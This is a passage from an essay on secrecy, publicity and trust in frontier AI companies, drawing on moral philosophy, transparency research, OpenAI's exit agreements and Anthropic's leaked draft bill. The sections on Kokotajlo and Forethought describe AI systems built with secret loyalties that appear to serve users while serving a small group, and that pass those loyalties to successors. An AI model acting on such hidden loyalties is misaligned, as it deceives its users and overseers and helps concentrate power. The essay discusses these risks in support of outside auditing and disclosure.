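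Rawls also wanted people to be able to verify that others comply with the principles. The philosopher G. A. Cohen thought this too strict, because justice sometimes needs only a good-faith effort. In wartime Britain everybody was supposed to "do his bit", though nobody could have said exactly how much that was. One reply in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is that good faith may be enough when people's burdens are small compared with the benefits, but that people need more assurance about each other as the burdens grow. Amodei's statement that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely is a good-faith commitment of Cohen's kind. By this reasoning, it would be adequate if the danger were small, but people would need more assurance if the danger were large.

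### The case for acting in secret

The strongest philosophical defence of secrecy comes from utilitarians, who judge acts by how much happiness they produce. In *The Methods of Ethics*, first published in 1874, Henry Sidgwick concluded that an act may be right if a person can do it "with comparative secrecy", even though doing it openly would be wrong.

Sidgwick argued that some acts do good only as long as they are rare. If everyone chose celibacy, humanity would die out, but people can safely approve of it because the desire to marry doesn't depend on moral opinions. Restraint from lying does depend on them, and he thought that once everyone accepted that people may lie when they like, the feeling against lying would "decay and vanish". So a utilitarian who believes that a particular lie is justified has reason to keep that belief quiet. Sidgwick also thought the view that secrecy can make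 an act right should itself stay fairly secret. Philosophers call this esoteric morality.

The philosopher Bernard Williams called Sidgwick's view "Government House utilitarianism", because it suits colonial administrators who think they know what is good for the natives. In *Secrecy in consequentialism*, Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer defend Sidgwick against Williams and other critics. They write as consequentialists, a broader group who judge acts by their consequences but need not think that only happiness counts. The Polish version of their article, *Konsekwencjalizm i tajemnica* (2013), includes the case of a deserter with two small children who faces mandatory life imprisonment. Only one or two trustworthy people know what he did. The general quietly gives him duties behind the lines and has the records destroyed. If soldiers learned that fathers could desert without punishment,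 the army would fight less well, so it would be wrong to show this mercy openly. Because nobody learns of it, the children keep their father and the army is not weakened.

De Lazari-Radek and Singer also accept a much harder case, in which a surgeon could kill one patient on the operating table, without anyone suspecting, and use the organs to save four others. They think this would be right if she could be certain that it would stay secret. Real surgeons can't be certain of that, so de Lazari-Radek and Singer would probably advise them, even in private, never to consider it. They also have a good reply to Rawls. Someone deciding how to act wants to know what she ought to do, and a definition of morality that allows only publicly acceptable principles can leave that question unanswered.

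Brad Hooker, one of the philosophers de Lazari-Radek and Singer criticise, argued in reply in *Publicity in morality* (2010) that moral rules must be suitable for teaching and for justifying one's behaviour to other people, and that secret rules are not. He also notes that de Lazari-Radek and Singer accept strong reasons for openness in most circumstances, so the dispute is about exceptions.

*What's wrong with esoteric morality* (2020) argues that people know benefits and burdens largely from their own point of view, so a moral theory that some people should not believe cannot justify to them the burdens it assigns them. A small group deciding how much danger from AI everyone should accept has the same limited view. It can estimate how likely a disaster is, but it has to guess what other people would give up to avoid it.

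Admitting to esoteric morality also makes a person harder to trust. Singer used to argue that people should give away everything they could spare, but he later recommended about a tenth of income. After reading the article, the economist Bryan Caplan, who had once debated him, concluded in Bet On It's *Singer and the Noble Lie* that Singer was almost certainly feigning moderation for the greater good. Singer may simply have decided to stress a target that people would meet, but someone who has defended useful concealment in print will find it hard to prove that he isn't practising it.

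### A company that speeds up and doesn't say why

Suppose the executives of an AI company believe a less careful rival is about to overtake them. They buy more computing power, cut two months from safety testing and tell the public only that the next model will arrive early.

A follower of Sidgwick could defend these groups. Suppose they are right about the rival, and that by staying ahead they reduce the risk of catastrophe for everyone. If they explained themselves, the rival would hurry too and the benefit would disappear. People who insist on an explanation would then be asking for a more dangerous world in order to get a proper justification. As with the general and the deserter, the act helps people who don't know about it.

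This is a serious defence, but it depends on conditions that Sidgwick thought rare. The agent must have good reason to believe that few others will act in the same way. Every AI company can tell itself that its rivals are less careful, and if several secretly cut their testing for that reason, none of them gains a safer lead. The secret must also be kept. The general had only one or two people to worry about, whereas more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI spoke to a single reporter this autumn.

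The executives must also judge well when they stand to make a great deal of money. Sidgwick suspected that when a profession relaxes ordinary moral rules for itself, it usually does so "rather for the convenience of individuals" than for the good of the community. He also warned that concealment damages a person's habit of telling the truth. A company used to misleading the public about its pace may become less frank with its evaluators or its own board.

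Under Kant's test, the result depends on who would defeat the plan if they heard of it. The rival would defeat it by speeding up, which is a competitive response and hardly a moral protest. With Luban's repair, that response doesn't count against the company, just as the mafiosi's escape doesn't count against the police. But legislators and the public might also defeat the plan by refusing to accept the extra risk, and they would have excellent grounds for refusing. So the company can justify keeping its reasons from the rival far more easily than keeping them from everyone else, but unfortunately it does both when it stays silent in public.

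Under Rawls's condition, people who don't know whether they will be executives, rivals or bystanders must choose a principle on the understanding that everyone will know it. If everyone knew that careful companies were allowed to secretly cut corners to beat careless ones, each company would assume that the others were already doing it, and the principle would cause some of the haste it was meant to manage.

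A more general version of the plan still works when it is made public. A company can openly state that it wants to stay near the front so that less careful developers don't set the standards. Amodei published an argument much like this in his account of the Race to the Top, and Anthropic has carried on since. So the executives in the example could have disclosed the strategy and withheld only its timing. People could then have argued about whether any company should be allowed to follow it.

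### Power without witnesses

In the AI Futures Project essay, Kokotajlo objects to secrecy even if a secret project succeeds and builds superhuman systems that do what their makers want. A few executives and officials would then have unprecedented power over everyone else, and could tell their systems to help them take over the US government. In his milder example, leaders who had made reckless decisions might fear a trial if they gave up power, and ask their AI how to avoid one.

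Some of the choices he lists are political. A small group would decide whether the system should obey the company or the government if they disagreed, whether it should ever lie for the greater good, and whether it should alert the public if the people controlling it became corrupt. Few people would want a company's staff to settle these questions for their country, and if the group worked in secret, most wouldn't know it had happened.

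Kokotajlo used to think the answer was for good people to reach AGI first. He now expects things to be so chaotic that even good people will be tempted. He therefore wants chief executives to say publicly that training AGI in secret would be unsafe and unethical, and to promise not to do it. He also proposes that once a system reaches an agreed score on certain tests, its developer should post the results of its best internal models on a public leaderboard. He thinks that the more the rest of society knows, the harder it becomes for a tiny group to take control.

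In 2025 Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought examined the same danger in *AI-Enabled Coups*. They worried that someone might build secret loyalties into an AI system, so that it appeared to serve its users or the state while really serving one person or a small group. Such a system might pass its loyalty on to any successors it helped build. They also worried that a few people might have exclusive access to capabilities that would help them seize power. Their remedies include publishing the instructions that govern how models behave, sharing information about capabilities, and having outsiders audit systems for hidden loyalties.

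Facts are more useful than explanations for guarding against a coup, because someone planning one would publish convincing reasons for every decision. Outsiders would learn more from knowing what the best internal model can do, who may use it and whose orders it follows. Published reasons are more useful against the gradual abuses that Kokotajlo describes, in which decent people persuade themselves, one step at a time, that they should stay in charge, because each step is harder to take if they have to explain it to outsiders.

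### Good reasons and the right to decide

A company could explain itself fully and still have no right to make the decision. Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes this kind of objection to Amodei's proposal for slowing AI development. He believes that Amodei has a conscience and means what he writes, but argues that the AI industry should not design its own regulation. He thinks people should take Amodei's writing "just seriously enough to stop entrusting him with so much power".

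Part of Karpf's case is that Amodei's proposals would all benefit Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that the supervisors are there because the government requires them and can impose severe fines, whereas a company that invites its own evaluators can ask them to leave.

Amodei has since set out what he wants legislators to require of AI companies, which answers some of this criticism. And a proposal isn't bad just because it suits the person who makes it. But Karpf's main point would stand even if everything in Amodei's essay were true, because publishing an argument lets people judge it without giving them a vote on what the company does next.

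Political philosophers often describe authority as content-independent: a valid law binds people because of who made it, whether or not they find it persuasive. *Democratic Authority and State Secrecy* discusses government secrecy in these terms. An elected government can sometimes say "trust us" and point to the election. A company has no such authority, so if it wants people to accept a risk willingly, it can only offer its reasons. Disclosure is therefore still useful, even though Karpf's objection shows that it isn't enough. Legislators who want to take a decision away from a company need to know what the company was deciding and why.

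### Three ways to refuse

The duty in the argument comes from the danger, so it applies even to a company that says it owes the public no justification because it is a private firm. Such a company could point out that nobody expects a maker of soft drinks to publish its strategy, and that freedom-of-information laws, which bind governments, usually exempt trade secrets. But drug makers and airlines are mostly private too, and they must satisfy regulators that their products are safe.

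This comparison also limits what a company owes. A drug maker has to show evidence from its trials but needn't explain why it chose to work on diabetes. An AI company could likewise keep its pricing and its choice of customers to itself. Its reasons for how fast to build and how long to test are harder to classify, because those decisions are often both commercial judgements and judgements about risk.

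Another possible reply is that elected governments can review the reasons in confidence, just as representatives already read military secrets on voters' behalf. In principle, representatives could then assess the reasons for the public without revealing them to rivals. This is probably the best answer to the claim that people can't assess what they can't see.

A review that included legislators from several parties would be harder to turn into a conspiracy than a review by the president alone. Kokotajlo suggests that even a project whose leaders meant harm would want to tell the president early, because a president who was already part of the secret would see an employee who later raised the alarm as a traitor. The president would also lack the expertise to judge a safety case. During the Manhattan Project, officials hid the work from Congress, partly because they feared Congress would cut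 off the money, but they failed to hide it from Soviet spies. Kokotajlo notes in the AI Futures Project essay that Stalin knew more about the bomb than Congress did.

A confidential briefing in Washington would reach the representatives of only one country. In the nineteenth century, John Stuart Mill argued that voters should answer for their votes to people who had no vote, such as women. The same argument applies to the billions of people who can't vote in American elections but would be harmed by a catastrophe caused by an American company. If the company disclosed its reasons only in that briefing, these people couldn't assess them.

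The last reply is that published reasons may be rationalisations. Executives might make a decision for money and then write an essay justifying it as good for humanity. This wouldn't affect Kant's test, which applies to the principle of an action rather than the motive behind it. Readers can check an argument even if its author doesn't believe it. They need to know the real motive only if they want to predict what the company will do later, but they often do want to predict that.

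Giving reasons in public may also improve behaviour, even when the reasons are insincere. The political theorist Jon Elster calls this "the civilizing force of hypocrisy". Public speakers have to appeal to the common good, and they look like opportunists if they drop the appeal once it stops serving them. Mill likewise thought that people who must account for their conduct will avoid doing what they cannot decently justify. In his exchange with Amodei, for example, Nathan Calvin could hold Anthropic to what it had said in public.

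The evidence for Elster's theory is mixed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the political scientist Daniel Naurin found that industry lobbyists in the European Union appealed to self-interest more in public than in private. But lobbyists have clients who want to see them fight for them. An AI company may have a similar incentive, because it addresses investors as well as the public.

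### Secrecy under a public rule

In *Democratic Secrecy* (1999), the political theorist Dennis Thompson offers a way to reconcile the publicity principle with secrecy. A government may keep a policy or discussion secret if the decision to allow that kind of secrecy was itself open to public debate. Citizens don't see the content, but they know such secrets may exist and can argue about whether they should.

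American agencies use an extreme form of this when they refuse to confirm or deny that a document exists. Lawyers call it a Glomar response, after the *Glomar Explorer*, a ship the CIA used to raise a sunken Soviet submarine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that such answers can be acceptable if people have publicly discussed the permitted grounds and somebody checks how officials apply them. Sidgwick would have hidden the rule as well as the secret, so no outsider could object.

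Anthropic's treatment of METR's assessment falls in between. Readers know that the company redacted evidence and, in general terms, why, which is far better than the silence of the executives in the example. But Anthropic itself chose the rule and applied it to evidence about its own conduct, whereas Thompson meant a rule that citizens could debate and change.

A public rule can also be too vague to constrain a company. A company can announce without embarrassment that it will withhold anything harmful to reveal, because that rule forbids nothing. Kant's test has the same problem, since almost any maxim passes if it is phrased generally enough. One way to check a rule is to look for a secret that the company would find convenient to keep but that the rule would force it to disclose.

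The executives who cut two months of testing could have published a better rule a year earlier. They might have written that the company may shorten testing if it believes a less careful rival is about to overtake it, that it won't announce this at the time, and that it will give its reasons to a named outside body within a week. Legislators would then have known that the company claimed this right while they still had time to take it away, and the rival would have learned little that it didn't already suspect.

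## What secrecy does to public trust

Few people will read safety cases, even if companies publish all of them. Everyone else has to decide whether to trust the people who wrote and checked them. Advocates of openness often argue that secrecy destroys this trust.

The philosopher Onora O'Neill thinks people should aim to trust the trustworthy and distrust everyone else, rather than simply to trust more. In her Reith Lectures, published as *A Question of Trust* (2002), and in *Linking Trust to Trustworthiness* (2018), she distinguishes trust, an attitude people have towards others, from trustworthiness, which depends on what those others are like. Victims of fraud, for example, trusted someone untrustworthy. To avoid such mistakes, people need to judge whether someone is honest, competent and reliable at a particular task. O'Neill might trust a teacher to teach a class but not to drive the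 school minibus. Similarly, someone could trust Anthropic to report its test results honestly but doubt its forecasts.

By this standard, a policy that lowers trust can be a success. Suppose half the companies in an industry are reliable, and the public, unable to tell which, gives every company a trust score of 50 out of 100. A new disclosure rule then raises the reliable companies' score to 60 and cuts the others' to 20. Average trust falls from 50 to 40, but people can now tell the two groups apart.

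O'Neill also thinks deception damages trust more than secrecy does. A doctor can keep her patients' records private and still be trustworthy, and a company can publish thousands of pages that mislead people.

### Experiments on openness

Most of the experiments on openness and trust concern governments. *The Effect of Transparency on Trust in Government* (2013), by Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen, Gregory Porumbescu and colleagues, reports two similar series of three experiments, one in the Netherlands and one in South Korea. The researchers varied how openly a government presented information to participants, then measured their trust in it. In both countries, openness had little effect on trust and sometimes lowered it. The negative effect was much stronger in South Korea. The researchers attributed this difference to cultural values such as attitudes to authority, but that explanation is tentative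 because the two countries differ in many other ways.

Openness might lower trust by showing people that officials decide things less wisely than they had imagined. That loss of trust would be an improvement by O'Neill's standard. But people might also mistake ordinary doubts and compromises for incompetence, and trust a decent government too little. The experiments can't distinguish these cases because they measured how much people trusted a government, not how much trust it deserved.

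Publishing the reasons for a decision may do about as much for public acceptance as opening up the whole process. In *When Does Transparency Generate Legitimacy?* (2014), Jenny de Fine Licht, Daniel Naurin and colleagues gave people short written scenarios about representatives making decisions in schools, then asked how acceptable they found the procedure. The scenarios differed in whether the representatives met openly or behind closed doors, and whether they justified the decision afterwards. Participants found a closed procedure more acceptable when the representatives carefully justified their decision afterwards. An open meeting did better than this only when the representatives behaved almost as well as theorists of democratic deliberation would like.

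This result is good news for companies that would publish their reasons but not their minutes. But participants in such a scenario have little reason to suspect that a justification is a rationalisation, whereas readers of a company's essay often have reason to. The experiment measured only how observers reacted, and publicity may also change what decision-makers say to each other.

De Fine Licht also found, in *Policy Area as a Potential Moderator of Transparency Effects* (2014), that openness did less for the legitimacy of decisions that trade off human life and well-being than for less sensitive ones. Many people are offended to see anyone weigh lives against other goods. A frontier developer that explained its reasoning honestly would have to do this openly, by stating how much risk of catastrophe it accepts for the sake of faster medical progress or a lead over its rivals. It could easily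 lose trust to a competitor that published platitudes.

*Can Sunlight Disperse Mistrust?* (2023), a meta-analysis of several dozen studies by Qing Wang and Zhenyu Guan, found that transparency had a small positive effect on trust in government on average, though the results varied with the kind of transparency and the design of the study. *25 Years of Transparency Research* (2017), a broader review of 177 studies by Maria Cucciniello, Porumbescu and Grimmelikhuijsen, concluded that transparency had done more to improve financial management and reduce corruption than to increase trust. O'Neill could welcome this, because a less corrupt government deserves more trust even if the public doesn't trust it more.

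### When people trust a secret too much

Secrecy can also make people trust information more. In three experiments on foreign policy, described in *The Secrecy Heuristic* (2014), Mark Travers, Leaf Van Boven and Charles Judd found that participants gave more weight to information when they were told it was secret. Participants also rated government documents as better when they believed them to be secret rather than public, and judged other people's decisions more favourably when those decisions were based on secret information. The researchers concluded that people use secrecy as a shortcut for judging quality.

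An AI executive may benefit from this effect when he says that outsiders would agree with him if they could see what he has seen. The effect could also make alarming claims more persuasive. When anonymous insiders told Axios this autumn that unreleased models were far more powerful than anything on sale, some readers may have believed them more readily because the models were hidden. But this is a guess, since the experiments were about governments. Secret intelligence has the prestige of spies and satellites, whereas people may assume that a company keeps secrets mostly to protect its profits.

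Some economists would expect people to react to secrecy with suspicion. In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately published versions of an argument now known as unravelling. Suppose each company has a safety score from 1 to 5, with each score equally common, and can prove its score at no cost. If every company stayed silent, outsiders would assume an average score of 3, so companies with a 4 or 5 would gain by publishing. The silent companies would then have scores of 1, 2 or 3, which average 2, so those with a 3 would publish as well. That would leave an average of 1.5, so companies with a 2 would publish too. In the end only companies with a 1 would stay silent, and outsiders would infer that score from their silence.

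Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested this in a laboratory game for *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021). One player saw a secret number and could either report it truthfully or say nothing. That player earned more if the other player guessed high, and the guesser earned more for accuracy. Players with low numbers often kept quiet, as the theory implies they might, but the guessers weren't suspicious enough of the silence and guessed too high. Their guesses improved when they learned the true number after each round.

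The public rarely gets such feedback about AI companies, except through leaks and accidents. AI companies also have legitimate reasons to keep quiet, so their silence is weaker evidence of bad news than silence in the game. But a company that does have bad news can credibly give the same reasons for its silence.

### From governments to AI companies

Some of these findings probably apply to AI companies better than others. People generally prefer decisions that come with reasons, so de Fine Licht's result about justification seems likely to carry over, though the size of the effects may differ. Many citizens judge their government by which party is in power, and one more document won't change their minds. Most people know little about how Anthropic or Google makes decisions, so they could be easier to sway. In the experiments, researchers chose what participants read, but a company chooses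 its own disclosures, so sensible readers should discount flattering ones.

In August 2024, the Pew Research Center asked 5,410 American adults how much confidence they had in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 59% had little or none (*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Among the AI experts Pew surveyed, 55% also had little or none, which suggests that ignorance of the technology isn't the main cause of this distrust.

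In the 2025 Bentley-Gallup survey, 31% of Americans said they trusted businesses "some" or "a lot" to use AI responsibly, up from 21% in 2023. But "businesses" includes banks and supermarkets as well as the few companies that train frontier models.

Americans seem to want outside checks on AI. For *Reward, Risk, and Regulation* (2025), Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, asked them to choose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, and having fewer rules so that it could develop faster. Eighty per cent chose to keep the rules. When asked who should test AI systems for safety, 72% picked independent experts. Neither question was about a company's strategic reasoning, and someone could want independent tests without wanting to read a chief executive's forecasts.

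These surveys can't show that secrecy causes the distrust. Respondents may be worried about their jobs or privacy, or may dislike technology billionaires. They may also distrust the companies for what they have publicly said about the dangers. The surveys also predate this year's break-ins by AI agents, so the figures may have changed.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Leaks can show more directly how people react to a secret, because people can compare what they thought of the company before and after the leak. On 17 May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in the Vox article *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or disclose that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although he expected this to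 cost him about 85% of his family's net worth.

Altman responded the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said that the provision should never have been in the documents, and that he hadn't known about it and was embarrassed. A few days later Piper published company documents that made it harder to believe he hadn't known. Altman had signed papers in April 2023 that gave OpenAI broad powers over former employees' equity, and senior executives had signed exit documents containing the threat. He may have signed the papers without reading them closely. OpenAI then told former employees that it would not cancel their equity, and released most of them from their promise not to criticise it.

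Most of the outrage was about what the clause said. Threatening to take back pay that people have earned would look bad in a published contract too, and OpenAI could hardly have recruited safety researchers if it had advertised the clause. The clause is a good example of a policy that fails Kant's test, since those who would have objected had good grounds. Secrecy also mattered because it let the policy last. The gap between OpenAI's public and private positions made things worse, since the company had said it would build AI openly and for everyone's benefit.

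The agreements also affected how much outsiders could learn from former employees' silence. As an invented example, suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that a departing safety researcher has serious worries, and that 60% of worried researchers would speak out if they were free to. If the researcher says nothing, the chance that she is worried falls to about 29%. But if an agreement means that only 5% of worried researchers would speak out, her silence lowers the chance only to about 49%. Anyone who was reassured because few former employees complained was relying on nearly worthless evidence. After the leak, people justifiably trusted OpenAI less.

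Anthropic had a smaller problem of the same kind. In July 2024 its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged on LessWrong that some of its severance agreements had included promises not to disparage the company. He said that Anthropic was removing these clauses from its standard agreements, that anyone who had signed one could say so, and that the company regretted having been unclear about this. The reaction was much milder, probably in part because McCandlish was open about the agreements. What he disclosed was also less shocking, because the agreements applied in narrower circumstances and nobody had reported a comparable threat to equity that employees had already earned.

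### Anthropic's draft bill

In June 2026 Anthropic publicly called for governments to have the power to block risky AI models (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*). It later gave a few congressional offices a confidential draft of a federal law based on its proposals. Politico published the draft on 16 October.

The draft would let the government block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026). *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that the danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would need a federal court order to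 block a model, and no other agency could suspend one. Independent evaluators would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours. A company could pay its own evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. The draft would also override state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

Safety advocates were furious. Nathan Calvin, who later listed his complaints about Anthropic, called himself "viscerally angry". Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, found the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill that a Republican and a Democrat had introduced in July. Anthropic's draft set no standards for evaluators, who could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

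Hashim also objected to the rules for blocking a model. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the Commerce Department or the evaluators. It would have to weigh how an order might harm the developer, its users and the public, but Calvin noted that the draft didn't require it to weigh the harm of leaving the model available. The draft also seemed to stop state courts and legislatures from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, so a dangerous model might become harder to stop than under existing law. The Commerce Department could never set its own standards, so stronger rules would require another act of Congress. Hashim credited the draft with good provisions on security, containment failures and the automation of AI research, some of them better than those in the FRONTIER Act.

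Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, wrote the company's reply. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints it with objections. Cimino said that policymakers had wanted to see Anthropic's public proposals as a bill, and that the draft left out some things the company wanted, partly because ideas such as pacing AI development were too new. He defended the role of the courts, saying that the power to halt a model is substantial and officials could abuse it. He said the risk thresholds came from California law, but that it was probably time to reconsider them.

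Mowshowitz accepted that abuse was a danger but thought the government should be able to take a model down at once and argue about it afterwards. Cimino had compared the procedure to emergency powers over workplace safety. Mowshowitz answered that workplace accidents are ordinary dangers, whereas a mistake with frontier AI could be impossible to undo. He added that even under workplace law, the government can get a temporary order without notifying the employer first.

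Amodei explained further in a long post in December, summarised by a Chinese financial news outlet in 华尔街见闻's *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026). He described the draft as an attempt to put Anthropic's framework into legislative language at the request of congressional offices, and not even a first draft of a full bill. He took responsibility for two mistakes the company had made, packaging the text so that it looked like a complete bill and wording the preemption clause too broadly. He also said he had never read the text because it wasn't a serious attempt to pass a law. If it had been, he said, he would have read every word twice, spent weeks talking to members of Congress and probably published it.

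This explanation is plausible, since Amodei had worked much harder on an earlier bill. He says he personally wrote several alternative designs for SB 1047, a 2024 California safety bill, drafted most of Anthropic's letter proposing amendments, and called the governor. But the explanation is not very reassuring, because congressional staff could have copied language from an informal draft into a real bill, and they might reasonably have assumed that Anthropic's chief executive had approved it.

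#### Secrecy, content or a double standard?

The critics objected mostly to the draft's content. If Anthropic had published the draft with the same thresholds and court procedure, Hashim and Calvin would still have called it weak. If it had privately circulated a stronger bill than the FRONTIER Act, safety advocates would probably have cared much less about the secrecy. Lobbyists often share draft language with congressional offices, and a company may reasonably want to find out whether an idea is workable before a public debate about it.

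Secrecy delayed the criticism. Within four days of publication, Anthropic admitted that its preemption language was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Cimino replied that the new wording would make clearer that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down a model. Outside lawyers could have pointed out the imprecision before Congress saw the draft. By comparison, the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act shared a discussion draft in June, a month before introducing their bill.

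The gap between Anthropic's public and private positions is harder to measure. On blocking models, the draft arguably fits what the company said in June, since a court order is a way for the government to block a model. Critics thought the conditions were so demanding that officials would rarely succeed, but that disagreement is about the power's strength. The gap is clearer on preemption. Cimino said that since 2024 Anthropic had wanted Congress to override state safety laws only in exchange for a very strong federal standard, and that any preemption should be narrow. He and Amodei then conceded that the draft's wording didn't match this position.

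The leak let outsiders read the draft but not the reasoning behind it. Hashim thought that Anthropic was protecting itself after the Trump administration had targeted it, and that it had put its business interests first. Fear of political abuse would be a respectable reason for involving the courts, and Anthropic could have defended it in public. Amodei attributed the broad preemption clause to careless drafting. How far to trust the company's next proposal depends on which explanation is right, and outsiders can't tell from the text alone.

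Anthropic's public position has since moved towards its critics'. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that Amodei's essay of 30 November argued that a federal law should "primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling", leaving states free to go further in most areas. The backlash may have caused this change, but there are other possible reasons. Amodei had been calling for slower development since September, and Lotz notes that the balance of power in Washington was about to shift and that calls for new restrictions were growing.

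In October, safety advocates had complained that Amodei was asking for too little regulation. His December post lost him trust with a different group. In it he revealed that Anthropic had pushed for laws stronger than California's SB 53 in several states, including Florida, Utah and Massachusetts, and that for each of his newspaper essays there had been many similar efforts in private. 华尔街见闻 reports that the post drew nearly 1.9 million views and a lot of criticism. One user asked why the head of a private AI company was designing American laws, and others accused him of trying to suppress open-source competitors. If he had kept quiet about the lobbying, these new critics might have trusted him more, but they would have known less about what he was doing.

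Amodei seems to accept that distrust can be healthy. In his October reply to Calvin, which Mowshowitz reprints, he wrote that something would be wrong if a company of Anthropic's size didn't face harsh criticism almost every day. He agreed that Anthropic could have handled some things better, including the draft bill. To argue that the company was trustworthy overall, he pointed to costly decisions such as strict biological safeguards and a refusal to sell to Chinese companies. Such sacrifices are better evidence than statements of good intentions, though a company can have several motives for making them.

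Altman said he hadn't known about the equity clause, and Amodei said he hadn't read the draft bill. In O'Neill's terms, each defended his honesty in a way that made him look less competent. People who believe both men still have reason to ask for the documents, because a chief executive can't vouch for something he hasn't read.

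## What happens to a group's discussions when they are published

The candour objection to openness is that people may write less frankly when they know outsiders will read their documents. A researcher at a frontier developer who half suspects that a safety test is flawed might say so to five colleagues but not in a document that will be published. She might instead keep quiet, go along with the majority, or raise the matter over lunch, where nobody takes notes. The published record would then leave out part of how the group reached its decision. If she says nothing, the decision may also be worse, because her colleagues never hear her doubt.

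### Why an audience can make people conform

The economist Andrea Prat, in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (2005), distinguished between seeing the results of an expert's action and seeing the action itself. Seeing the results helps the expert's employer, but seeing the action can do harm, because an expert who cares about his reputation may ignore what he privately knows and do what people expect of a competent expert. Prat showed that the employer can then get worse work and find it harder to tell good experts from bad ones.

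Suppose a company asks an adviser whether a new model is safe to release. Before she looks, everyone thinks there is a 30% chance that it is dangerous. Half of all advisers are able and always find the truth, while the other half just toss a coin. She doesn't know which kind she is. Her analysis suggests that the model is dangerous, which raises the chance of danger to about 56%, so the company badly needs to hear her finding.

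Suppose outsiders see only her recommendation and assume it is honest. Able advisers warn 30% of the time, because that is how often models are dangerous, whereas coin-tossers warn 50% of the time. An adviser who warns therefore has a 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.5), or 37.5%, chance of being able. An adviser who says the model is safe has a 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.5), or about 58%, chance. If she cares mainly about her reputation, she will call the model safe. Every other adviser has the same incentive, so their advice becomes worthless.

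Now suppose outsiders judge her by whether she turns out to be right. If she is wrong, they know she isn't able. If she is right, the chance that she is able is 1 / (1 + 0.5), or about 67%. A warning has a 56% chance of being right, so if she warns the company, outsiders will on average put the chance that she is able at 37.5%. If she calls the model safe, the average is about 29%, so warning the company is now better for her reputation.

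Outsiders often can't judge advice about dangerous AI by its results. If a company never releases a model because an adviser warned against it, people may never find out whether the adviser was right.

### The Federal Reserve's transcripts

The best natural experiment comes from the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets interest rates for the US central bank, the Federal Reserve. Its 19 members are seven governors in Washington and twelve regional bank presidents, though only twelve members vote at a time. From the 1970s, staff taped the meetings to help them write the minutes. Members believed staff then erased the tapes, and most didn't know staff had kept typed transcripts. They found out in October 1993, when Congress was pressing the chairman, Alan Greenspan, for more openness. The Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts with a five-year delay, and later agreed to do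 the same for all future ones.

Researchers can therefore compare what the same people said before and after they learned that outsiders would read their words. Greenspan had warned Congress that publication would produce "a sterile set of bland pronouncements" and that members would settle matters privately before meetings.

Ellen Meade (2005), in *The FOMC*, coded the transcripts of Federal Open Market Committee meetings from 1989 to 1997, recording whether each member agreed with Chairman Greenspan's proposal in the discussion and in the vote. By her corrected figures, voting members voiced disagreement about the interest rate 11.8% of the time but dissented in only 7.5% of official votes, so the voting record alone understated the disagreement.

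In *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (2008), Meade and David Stasavage then found that members voiced less dissent from Greenspan's proposals once they expected publication. In an earlier version of the paper, they reported this effect both for opinions on the current interest rate and for opinions on the "bias", the committee's leaning about future changes.

Swank, Swank and Visser (2006), in *Transparency and Pre-meetings*, used Meade's data to examine Greenspan's other prediction, that the real discussion would move elsewhere. They compared 32 meetings before 1993 with 32 afterwards, counting only voting members.

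| Number of dissents | 1989–92 | 1994–97 |
|---|---|---|
| Voiced by governors | 17 | 5 |
| Voiced by regional presidents | 31 | 22 |
| Governors' votes | 16 | 2 |
| Regional presidents' votes | 19 | 11 |

Voiced dissent fell by 71% among governors but by only 29% among regional presidents. This fits Greenspan's prediction, because the governors worked in the same place and could talk beforehand without the presidents. Laurence Meyer, who became a governor in 1996, recalled that the governors' meeting the day before was a "much truer give-and-take". But he arrived after the change, so his memories can't show that the practice was new. Greenspan may also have become more dominant over the governors for other reasons. Easier decisions probably don't explain the fall, since the committee changed interest rates twice as often in the later period.

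Less dissent doesn't necessarily mean worse discussion. In *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (2018), Hansen, McMahon and Prat used software that sorts words into topics to study what else changed. They separated the part of each meeting in which members presented prepared views of the economy from the part in which they reacted to Greenspan's proposal for interest rates. In the second part, the average member spoke about 30% more words after the change but made 16% fewer statements and asked 29% fewer questions. Members seemed to be reading out speeches more and talking to each other less.

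Publication may not have caused all of this. The Fed lightly edited the later transcripts, perhaps removing short interjections, and economic conditions changed too. So Hansen and colleagues also compared newer members with more experienced ones at the same meetings, reasoning that newer members had more to prove and would react more strongly to publication.

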